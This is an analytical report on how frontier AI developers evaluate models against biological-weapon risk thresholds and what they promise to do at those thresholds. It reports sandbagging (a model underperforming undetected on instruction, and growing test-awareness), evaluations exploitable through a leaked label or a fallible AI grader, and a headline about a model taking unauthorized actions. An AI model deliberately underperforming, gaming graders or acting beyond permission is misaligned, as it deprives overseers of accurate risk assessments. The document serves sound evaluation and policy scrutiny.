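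OpenAI set the cut-offs for the three newest tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the mutation test, it also considered what a simple statistical method could achieve. None of these cut-offs is based on a human baseline. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says setting them is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports that the company used the same four tests again in October to assess a model intended for work such as medicinal chemistry and genomics.

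OpenAI has retired two earlier tests for Critical that turned out to be flawed. In one, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to find those that would bind to a target. Only one ever did, which the model was not supposed to know. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some unfinished versions had learned this from a label left in the test's software. A model that knew it could pick one protein at random and be right about 20% of the time, against a cut-off of 30%.

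In the other retired test, models had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins in the cell. GPT-6 Astra beat a free design tool in 11% of cases, against OpenAI's cut-off of 90%. But another AI model marked the designs, and nobody checked its predictions in a laboratory. A model could have raised its score by learning to exploit the marker's mistakes instead of designing better sequences. Both flaws would tend to make a model look more capable than it was, so they do not undermine the earlier findings that models fell short.

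### What OpenAI added for GPT-6.2

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added three tests that it calls exploratory, and an exercise with outside experts. Turner quotes the company's descriptions of all four.

In the first test, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results will support the hypothesis. The test uses 21 experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet shared. A scientist who could make these predictions well would waste less time on ideas that fail, whether they were developing a medicine or a weapon.

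The test is very small, though, so a model with a useful ability could easily score poorly. If there is one yes-or-no hypothesis for each result and half of them are true, random guessing would get at least 15 of the 21 right about 4% of the time, which makes 15 roughly the lowest score that luck is unlikely to explain. A model whose true accuracy was 65%, which would be valuable to a research team, would reach 15 only about one time in three.

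In another test, the model has to invent computational methods for problems in biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. Otherwise, a model could do well by carefully applying a standard technique, or by proposing an original method that gives wrong answers. OpenAI includes the test because open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for.

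The third test concerns the other route to Critical, in which a model does all the work itself. Sequitur Research, an outside group, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. It planned the experiments, operated the instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data without human guidance once it had started. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-funded facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would cause concern, so no score on this test could have changed the model's rating.

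In the expert exercise, OpenAI invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas in a version of the model without safeguards. This is a form of red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a system before an attacker does. The specialists worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine familiar concepts into anything new.

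This is the most direct evidence OpenAI has published on original ideas, and it points clearly towards a rating below Critical. But the experts kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist looking for an idea to pursue. The Critical threshold concerns experts, who might get much more out of the same model by bringing their own ideas and pressing it on its better suggestions. An exercise in which the two experts used all their knowledge would have fitted the threshold better, but it would also have been riskier because they might have produced a dangerous design.

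### SecureBio's independent test

OpenAI also let SecureBio, an outside testing group, examine GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17. SecureBio got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

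Its best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which also supplies the virology questions in OpenAI's own set. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%.

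All-or-nothing marking makes this gap look larger than it is. Suppose a question has six statements and the chance of judging each one correctly is independent of the others. An expert who is right about each statement 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while a model that is right about each statement 92% of the time will do so about 61% of the time. The model is still clearly better, but its score is nearly three times the expert's when its accuracy on each statement is only 14 percentage points higher.

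VCT tests whether someone can troubleshoot an experiment that has gone wrong. That skill is close to what a novice needs to make a known agent, but the test is much less informative about whether a model can help design a novel one. A model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to generate new ideas. Once models had doubled the experts' score, further gains on VCT could add little evidence about whether a model had reached the Critical threshold.

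SecureBio found no clear jump in biology performance overall. GPT-6.2 Astra did a little better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of very specialised knowledge. Scores on that test had already fallen from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of these score changes may come from refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, so a model that refuses more of the hard ones can appear to improve. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests and did better than competing models on the rest. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

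Models have improved more on other tests, including one in which SecureBio asks AI agents to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers that describe them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% of the published performance on average, and GPT-6 Astra reached 83%. GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, ranged from 78% to 107%, outperforming the original tool on some tasks. Much of the ability to design biology lies in specialised tools like these. A RAND study, summarised in the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026), found that seven general-purpose agents could already choose such tools and start using them.

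SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards the most important. It tests whether models refuse one class of dangerous request when the biology classifiers are switched off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all the requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was never exposed to this weakness, but the early model would have refused almost none of these requests from an attacker who got past the classifiers.

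OpenAI had its own refusal tests, but an outside tester, SecureBio, found this fault, or at least reported it first. SecureBio had 18 days between its first access and its final report. That was long enough to find a fault that appears as soon as someone asks the right questions, but probably too short to notice an ability that emerges only after weeks of work with an expert.

### Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1

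Anthropic relies more on human-run evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, separates biological and chemical evaluations run by humans from those run automatically. Only two of the automated evaluations concern CB-2. One asks the model to work out the rules behind a set of RNA sequences and design better sequences, and the other is a prediction task on the kind of viral shell that OpenAI also uses in its tests.

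Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 mostly on how the model performed when experts and non-experts tried to use it for harmful ends, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis. The model fell short in strategic judgment, producing expert-level ideas, and giving technical advice with the right amount of confidence.

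These are sensible things to look for, because a world-leading specialist is valuable to a team partly for knowing which of ten plausible plans will fail, and a model that recommends all ten with equal confidence doesn't offer that judgment. These things are also hard to test for automatically, because the few people qualified to judge the right answer often disagree about it.

The history of the Mythos models explains why Anthropic is not certain of its verdict. In June, when Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, it added that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the wording Anthropic used until May, that finding would have settled the first half of the question and left only the scale of harm to decide. Under the current wording it does not, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a missing expert.

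Mythos 5.1 then improved on its predecessor in much of its scientific work, and it leads on most of the life-science tests that Anthropic and its partners use, including protein design. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, argues that for decisions about risk it is fair to assume the newer model is at least as dangerous in every respect, and notes that some of the biology reviewers disagreed. Both positions can be reasonable, because a model may do better on tests with definite answers while an expert who works with it for a day sees no improvement in its judgment.

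The outside analysis concludes, as Anthropic did, that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but describes the evidence as thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had not added any new automated tests for CB-2 since May. It also disclosed no independent check of its biological findings, although it had let outside testers study other risks, such as the automation of AI research.

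The last complaint is the strongest, because a second opinion is most useful when a judgment rests on opinion. As an example of how this could work, the same analysis points to SecureBio's review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the longer documents in which the company assesses its models' dangers between releases. A reviewer who could read all the confidential evidence and ask questions about it could publish a conclusion without revealing anything dangerous. OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic on outside review by having SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra directly, though those tests provide little evidence about the ideas that most concern the two pandemic experts.

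### Does failing the proxies mean that a model is safe?

Both companies argue that their model cannot give an expert the help that the threshold describes, because it failed at harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a novel pathogen. OpenAI explains part of this reasoning for its test on the human protein. Predicting the effect of small changes, with half the data supplied, is a more constrained problem than designing something new, so a model that does poorly at prediction is likely to do poorly at design.

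It is reasonable to infer that a model that fails basic tasks will also fail harder ones that depend on them. But the tests cover only some of the ways a model could help an expert. It could also suggest a direction, find an overlooked paper or write software. It could explain why an experiment failed, which Astra does better than most specialists. To conclude that a model is below the red line, a developer has to believe that these other kinds of help would not be enough to cross it.

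A model that misses the cut-off can also still be a good deal of help. In the gene-therapy test, a score of 1 means the model put all the variants in the right order, and a score of 0 means its order was no better than chance. Suppose a scientist can make only the tenth of the variants a model ranks highest, and both the predictions and the real results follow a bell curve. With no model, 10% of the scientist's choices would be among the best tenth. With a simple, freely available biological model, which scores 0.288, the share would be about 22%. It would be about 35% with GPT-6 Astra, which scores 0.528, and about 40% with a model at the cut-off of 0.600.

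Astra therefore gives most of the benefit that a model exactly at the cut-off would give. The benefit increases gradually, with no sudden change between 35% and 40%, and the cut-off is just a convenient point in that range. A developer that takes a score below the cut-off to mean that the model gives no help is misinterpreting the test.

#### Elicitation and effort

OpenAI acknowledges that its scores are "a lower bound on potential capabilities". More training on the subject, better instructions or longer attempts could raise them. An attacker has months to find the right approach, while a developer usually has weeks and many other risks to test.

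For example, the outside analysis of Mythos 5.1 estimates that human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources. The model could use a specialised processor, two hours of computing with its tools and one million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At Anthropic's prices, the tokens cost $50. The human participants had two to three hours, and scientists with the right skills earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, so each human attempt was worth $300 to $750. The analysis recommends that Anthropic allow the model more computing or publish how the score changes as the allowance grows.

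Giving a model and a scientist the same budget would make a fair contest, but it is too low a standard for this purpose. Anthropic describes CB-2 in terms of a team with perhaps millions of dollars, which would not stop at $50. A graph of score against spending would be cheap to produce and would show whether the limit affected the result. If the score was still rising when the model ran out of tokens, the test measured the budget as much as the ability. The limit did no harm if the score had levelled off long before.

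Weak elicitation is especially troublesome because it can undermine every test at once. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of failing any one proxy test, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that it fails all four is less than 1%, so four failures are convincing evidence that a model is not dangerous. But if the failures share a cause, such as poor instructions or too small a budget, the chance could be as high as 30%. Having a different group run the same four tests with its own methods would therefore help much more than adding a fifth test with the same weakness.

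A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility has become harder to dismiss. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when researchers instructed it to. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested, and therefore worries about sandbagging in the biology results. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, but it has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. Its August 2026 Risk Report attributes the change to incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

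There is no evidence that either company's model deliberately underperformed in biology. The proxies also offer some protection against this, because predicting the behaviour of a human protein looks just like ordinary drug research. To hide only its dangerous abilities, a model would have to identify the task as a test of weapons-related abilities. A model that underperformed in all of biology would be easier to catch, because its scores on useful work would also fall. Mythos 5.1's scores on such work mostly rose.

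#### Secrecy and the number of experts

OpenAI did not publish what its two pandemic experts asked or what the model replied, because describing a near miss could point an attacker in the right direction. This is a good reason, but outsiders have only a two-sentence verdict and cannot tell whether the model produced nothing of interest or several ideas that the experts thought just short of creative.

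Two people are also a very small sample of expert opinion. Suppose a developer picks experts at random and each independently judges whether a model is dangerous. If two out of two say no, as many as 78% of all experts could still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. If ten out of ten say no, the figure falls to 26%. Real experts are neither random nor independent, and one with a decisive argument should count for more than nine without one. But experts do disagree, and a developer that consults only a few learns little about how much. Mowshowitz, who is not a biologist, doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at Critical but is "not so confident" about that.

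The verdicts are probably right despite these weaknesses. The two companies used different tests and different experts, and both found that their models were poor at original ideas. SecureBio saw no jump in ability, and the analysis that criticised Anthropic's evidence accepted the company's conclusion. Scores on three of OpenAI's four tests for Critical were so far below the cut-offs that a modest improvement in elicitation would probably not close the gap. But the evidence does not justify much confidence about the next model, because a margin that depends on a few experts' impressions could disappear between one release and the next without any automated test detecting the change.

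### What result would count as crossing

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to saying in advance which results would change its judgment. It has four test cut-offs for its Critical rating, and it inferred that GPT-6 Astra did not need that rating because the model missed all four. It has not said how many a model would have to pass. For the High rating, passing three out of four was enough for OpenAI to act as a precaution, and the same rule would be a natural choice for Critical. If a model passed only the gene-therapy test, where Astra is closest to the cut-off, OpenAI would presumably do more testing before deciding.

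Test scores alone would not be enough in either direction, because none of the four tests measures whether a model can come up with ideas. A reversal by the pandemic experts would matter more. If they left the secure room saying that the model had proposed a credible new threat they had not thought of, OpenAI would have direct evidence for the part of the threshold that the scores leave out. A rating of High would then be hard to justify, whatever the model's protein scores.

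Testing a model in a simulated laboratory is a first step toward judging whether it meets OpenAI's Critical threshold by the automated route. The evidence would be convincing if the model repeatedly took unfamiliar projects on harmless organisms from the first plan to a confirmed product in a real automated laboratory, without anyone correcting it. OpenAI would still have to decide how often the model must succeed, because a model that finished one project in ten would be a poor research assistant but could be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

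Anthropic's threshold calls for a comparison with people. The company could give Mythos 5.1 and several world-leading specialists the same difficult but harmless design problem, and ask other specialists to rank the proposals without knowing their source. A laboratory could then make the best designs and see which worked. If the judges ranked the model's proposals as highly as the specialists', and its designs worked about as often, that would be strong evidence that the model could substitute for scarce expertise. This comparison would need far fewer specialists than a randomised trial, since each could contribute several proposals.

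Results are more likely to be ambiguous than clear, so the rule for doubtful cases may matter more than the thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High while acknowledging that later trials might show it was not, which means a model has to be shown to be safe before it is treated as safe. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 and decided that it had not, but kept the same biological safeguards on the public version as on the previous model. Neither company has published how sure it must be that a model is below a threshold before it stops treating the model as if it had crossed it.

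## What developers promise to do at the threshold

A company that finds a dangerous ability in one of its models can promise to add safeguards before release, withhold the model, stop training, or delay only if its competitors do the same. Suppose a model could replace a world-leading specialist in pathogen design, and the company's best classifier misses one dangerous request in twenty. A company that had promised only to add safeguards could release the model with that classifier. One that had promised to withhold the model until it could contain the risk would have to keep it in-house, but could go on training a more capable version. A promise to stop training would also rule out that further training. A company whose promise depended on its competitors would first have to find out what they were doing.

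A promise to add *adequate* safeguards comes close to a promise to withhold, since the company has to keep the model back until the safeguards are good enough. The strength of the promise then depends largely on who decides what is good enough. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, six had conditions for halting both release and development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for halting release, and the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic only for halting development. Cohere had neither.

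### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic describing its original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, covered the case where a model needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), that Anthropic could not provide at once. According to METR's extracts, the company would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers or switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If it found none, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was theft. For any model as capable, it also said "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

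Even this promise had an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The promise was also incomplete for novel weapons, because Anthropic had promised to wait for the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, but had left them largely undefined.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions. The second contains its recommendations for every frontier developer, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

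At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, trusted access, payments to outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and security against theft. Anthropic will also identify the most worrying threats, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers.

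The industry recommendation is stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely, whether people use the model or steal it. Even attackers with ample resources and staff should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4, the second-highest of five levels that RAND has defined for protecting model weights.

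This difference matters because Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards on release mainly for attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", whereas the threshold for novel weapons describes a team with perhaps millions of dollars. Extending the same safeguards to more subjects would stop such a team from simply asking for help, but might not stop it if it paid skilled people to spend months looking for a way round them. Anthropic's plan is a minimum, and the company may do better. But it says it expects to meet the industry standard continuously for known weapons, and it says nothing similar about novel ones.

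Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce agreement across the industry about the risk, but its evidence on biology was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

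The ambiguity explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others, but it is a poor reason to drop a promise about Anthropic's own models. The company had already handled the same ambiguity by applying ASL-3 as a precaution, which it found feasible at reasonable cost. A better reason is that some safeguards are impossible, so the old promise could have forced Anthropic to stop indefinitely. But Anthropic's example is SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, which RAND calls "currently not possible". The recommended level for novel weapons is only about SL4.

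Anthropic could have kept the old promise and made it easy to keep by defining weak safeguards for the higher levels. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. As a result, readers can now compare what the company plans to do with what it thinks safety requires. But Anthropic removed the promise shortly before it might have become difficult to keep. Four months after the rewrite, the company found it much harder than before to say that a model was below the threshold for novel weapons.

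### When Anthropic would delay

Version 3.4 still contains commitments to delay, in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Under another commitment, if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.

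Section 3.6 of the policy defines "highly capable" without mentioning biology. A model qualifies if it "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D" (research and development), meaning either that it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A model that could design a new pathogen from start to finish would therefore trigger neither commitment unless it also crossed the AI R&D threshold.

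Biology gets some indirect protection. If a model crossed both thresholds while Anthropic was in the lead, Anthropic's safety argument would have to follow the industry recommendations, including the one on novel weapons. Separately, for all its priority risks, Anthropic commits to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor that adopts a much better safeguard, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. But it "will not necessarily delay" in that case.

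Neither commitment to delay applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. A race would be most dangerous in this situation. Even if every competitor is careful, the commitment to match them is hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If it had four competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, its chance of having enough evidence about all four would be only 41%.

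Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification does little to help outsiders predict what Anthropic would do.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead with development and release. If their case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In such cases, Anthropic must also admit it if its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

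### OpenAI's halt at Critical

OpenAI has different duties at its two levels. It can train a High model if it has suitable security, but it promises not to release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company can argue that the safeguards are sufficient because, for example, attackers cannot get the model to help, monitoring would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

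At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This is one of the few promises by a leading developer to stop training a model because of what it could do in biology. OpenAI could not resume just by writing down the standard, as the quoted wording alone would allow, because it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. In biology, it also promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

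OpenAI has already rated one model, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that level for the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, while some other work on Astra continued under stricter security. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI evidently treats Critical as calling for much stronger protection rather than a permanent ban, and it would presumably treat the biology threshold the same way.

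The standard is unsettled. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the rewrite was still under way in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under another clause, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium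 risk". The clause concerns the level of safeguards, but lower safeguards make release easier, so Fortune's reading is a reasonable account of where the clause could lead.

Competitors can affect the decision even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

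The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. This criticism is strongest at the High threshold, where the commitment depends on the word "sufficiently", and weaker at Critical, where outsiders could at least ask whether OpenAI had stopped development.

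### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft makes the plainest promise. In the policy that METR quotes, Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until its mitigation practices improve enough. It does not mention competitors in this promise. If Amazon's safeguards cannot deal with a critical ability, it promises only that "we will not deploy the model" until it has found and added better ones, so it could keep training in the meantime.

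Google DeepMind mainly promises to require approval before release. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, allowed the release of a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level to outside users only after an "appropriate governance function" had accepted the argument for its safety. Google DeepMind gave examples of when the risk would be acceptable for "further development or deployment", which implies that it would otherwise stop, but it did not say so. In one example, security could be adequate if it matched that of competitors' models with similar abilities. In another, the company could publish a model's weights if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

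Meta's earlier framework set a firm rule, attaching the words "Stop development" to the Critical level and "Do not release" to High. In the 2026 version, Meta says that if a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, the company "would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Development and release must both still wait for safeguards, and "validated" is a stronger word than OpenAI's "specified". But the new wording describes when Meta would go ahead rather than when it would stop. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release.

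xAI, which makes the Grok models, is unusual in giving a number. It will release a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, using a test that it developed with SecureBio. A number is easier to check than "sufficiently", but this one is lenient. If each forbidden question had a 5% chance of getting an answer, somebody who asked 20 unrelated ones would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. If a risk proved "material and unjustifiable", xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The word "may" leaves the decision entirely to the company.

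### How independent reviewers grade the promises

Stelling and colleagues graded each company on whether it has a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the wording that earned their scores. The reviewers note that version 3 of Anthropic's policy "removed unilateral pause commitments", so Anthropic would probably score lower today.

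Some of the scores are open to question. Microsoft says it "will" pause and xAI says only that it "may", yet Microsoft's score is no more than half of xAI's. The reviewers also write that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20. The scores are more useful for finding weaknesses that many companies share than for ranking companies.

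Most companies hedge major steps like a pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final say. Promises have also become weaker over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, without a clear justification. Anthropic gave up more when it rewrote its framework, but published its reasons.

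Stronger promises seem possible. The median company scored 18% across all the criteria, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. But publishing a commitment is easier than keeping it, particularly for a company whose models are far from a threshold.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues for conditional promises because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards, the others would carry on, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic concludes that stopping alone could make the world less safe, so a company should promise only what makes sense whatever its rivals do. It acknowledges that this situation "has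 not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The claim that risk depends on every developer is right for pathogens once several developers have the ability, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If four companies block every dangerous request and a fifth with the same ability blocks none, attackers will use the fifth. Until a second company reaches the threshold, the first decides when the ability becomes available at all. Suppose its nearest rival is nine months behind. On the earlier invented figure of 20,000 expected deaths a year from wide access, withholding the model for those nine months would prevent 15,000 expected deaths, even if the rival then released everything.

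Anthropic accepts this reasoning for models that can automate AI research, since it promises to delay them while it has a clear lead. It does not explain why it hasn't made the same promise about novel weapons.

Whether rivals would carry on is less certain. Twenty companies had signed the commitments made at Seoul by December 2025, but METR found only twelve published safety policies, several of which have exceptions or vague wording. However, Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later built similar classifiers against biological weapons. One company's promise has therefore influenced others before, but following Anthropic then demanded much less of them than joining a long pause would now.

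The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a company would lose its place at the frontier if it held back. A company can withhold help with biology and still sell a model that writes software, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries. It would lose some customers and slow down useful research, but it would still have the income and the models it needs for safety work. With automated AI research, the dangerous ability is also the one that keeps a company ahead, so holding back would do far more harm to its competitive position. Yet Anthropic has promised to delay in some circumstances for automated research and has made no such promise for novel weapons, where it could withhold help with just one subject.

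Anthropic could answer that blocking a subject does nothing about theft, because thieves who had the weights could remove the safeguards. It could add that a company unable to protect its weights from a well-funded team might have to stop training altogether. The collective-action argument does have force for security, but it doesn't justify declining to make a firm promise about public access alone.

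The length of a pause matters too. OpenAI wrote that its security work in August 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it still released Astra in September. A company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, though one that lasted until somebody had solved a hard security problem might be harder to survive.

The argument also leaves out how a firm promise affects other companies. If two companies each promise to hold back if the other does, they can keep their word either by both holding back or by both going ahead. If one promises to hold back regardless, both have to hold back. A firm promise from a leading company might therefore do more than a conditional one to make rivals that have made conditional promises hold back. This works only if the rivals have made such promises and can check that the leading company is keeping its own.

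OpenAI takes a similar view of the problem, arguing that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they cross each of a series of shared thresholds. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a company would pass the check.

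### Can a red line move with competitors?

The Global Call defines red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances. A limit that a company may relax because of a competitor is not a red line by that definition. The strict definition makes sense because a second model that helps people design pathogens is dangerous for the same reasons as the first.

Small additions to the risk can accumulate, so the usual reply that a company achieves little by withholding what attackers can already get elsewhere is true only up to a point. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises the existing risk by 10%, and each considers that increase too small to matter, the risk ends up 61% higher.

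OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, because the company has to admit publicly what it is doing and remain safer than the rival it is responding to. But that rival by definition has worse safeguards, so remaining safer may not require much. The clause also covers a rival that has developed a dangerous model but not released it. The public has no access to such a model, so it is a weak reason for OpenAI to lower its protection against public misuse.

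A narrower exception would be easier to defend. A company could promise never to be the first to make the ability widely available, and to reconsider only after a rival had done so and could not withdraw it. The red line would then apply for as long as it could prevent the ability from spreading. None of the seven companies discussed here has made that promise about novel pathogens.

### Who promises what, and who may waive it

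The table lists what each company promises to do at its highest biological threshold, or about its most serious risks if it has no separate biological rule. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI reflect their policies as of December 2025. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework.

| Developer | Safeguards before release | Withholding release | Stopping development | Role of competitors | Who decides or may waive |
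|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plans ASL-3 or stronger protection over more uses | No firm promise for biology | No firm promise for biology | Commitments to delay depend on them, and cover only models that automate AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Yes | Until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | May adjust safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Company leadership; the board can reverse it |
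| Google DeepMind | Yes | Until an internal body accepts the safety argument | Implied, not stated | Security may match that of similar models | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | Yes | Until it has validated safeguards | Until it has validated safeguards | None in the promise itself | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, if it cannot mitigate the risk | Yes, if it cannot mitigate the risk | None in the promise itself | Designated senior executives |
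| Amazon | Yes | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | No | None in the promise itself | Senior leaders receive the test results |
| xAI | Yes | Until the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No firm promise; may shut a system down | None in the promise itself | Not clearly specified |

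## How access is limited in practice

Developers have mostly dealt with dangerous abilities by releasing a model and restricting part of it. They have rarely kept a whole model from the public, and never for long. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give models to selected partners first, slow some releases and pause some training, but that "neither is stopping". The most restricted release was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software, mainly because of its hacking skills. Two months later, the company put a model of the same class on general sale.

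### The layers of safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline. This training changes the model's weights, so the refusals work wherever the model runs. Developers don't rely on refusal alone, however, because a new version of a model can lack refusals that the previous one had. SecureBio found, for example, that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of one class of dangerous request.

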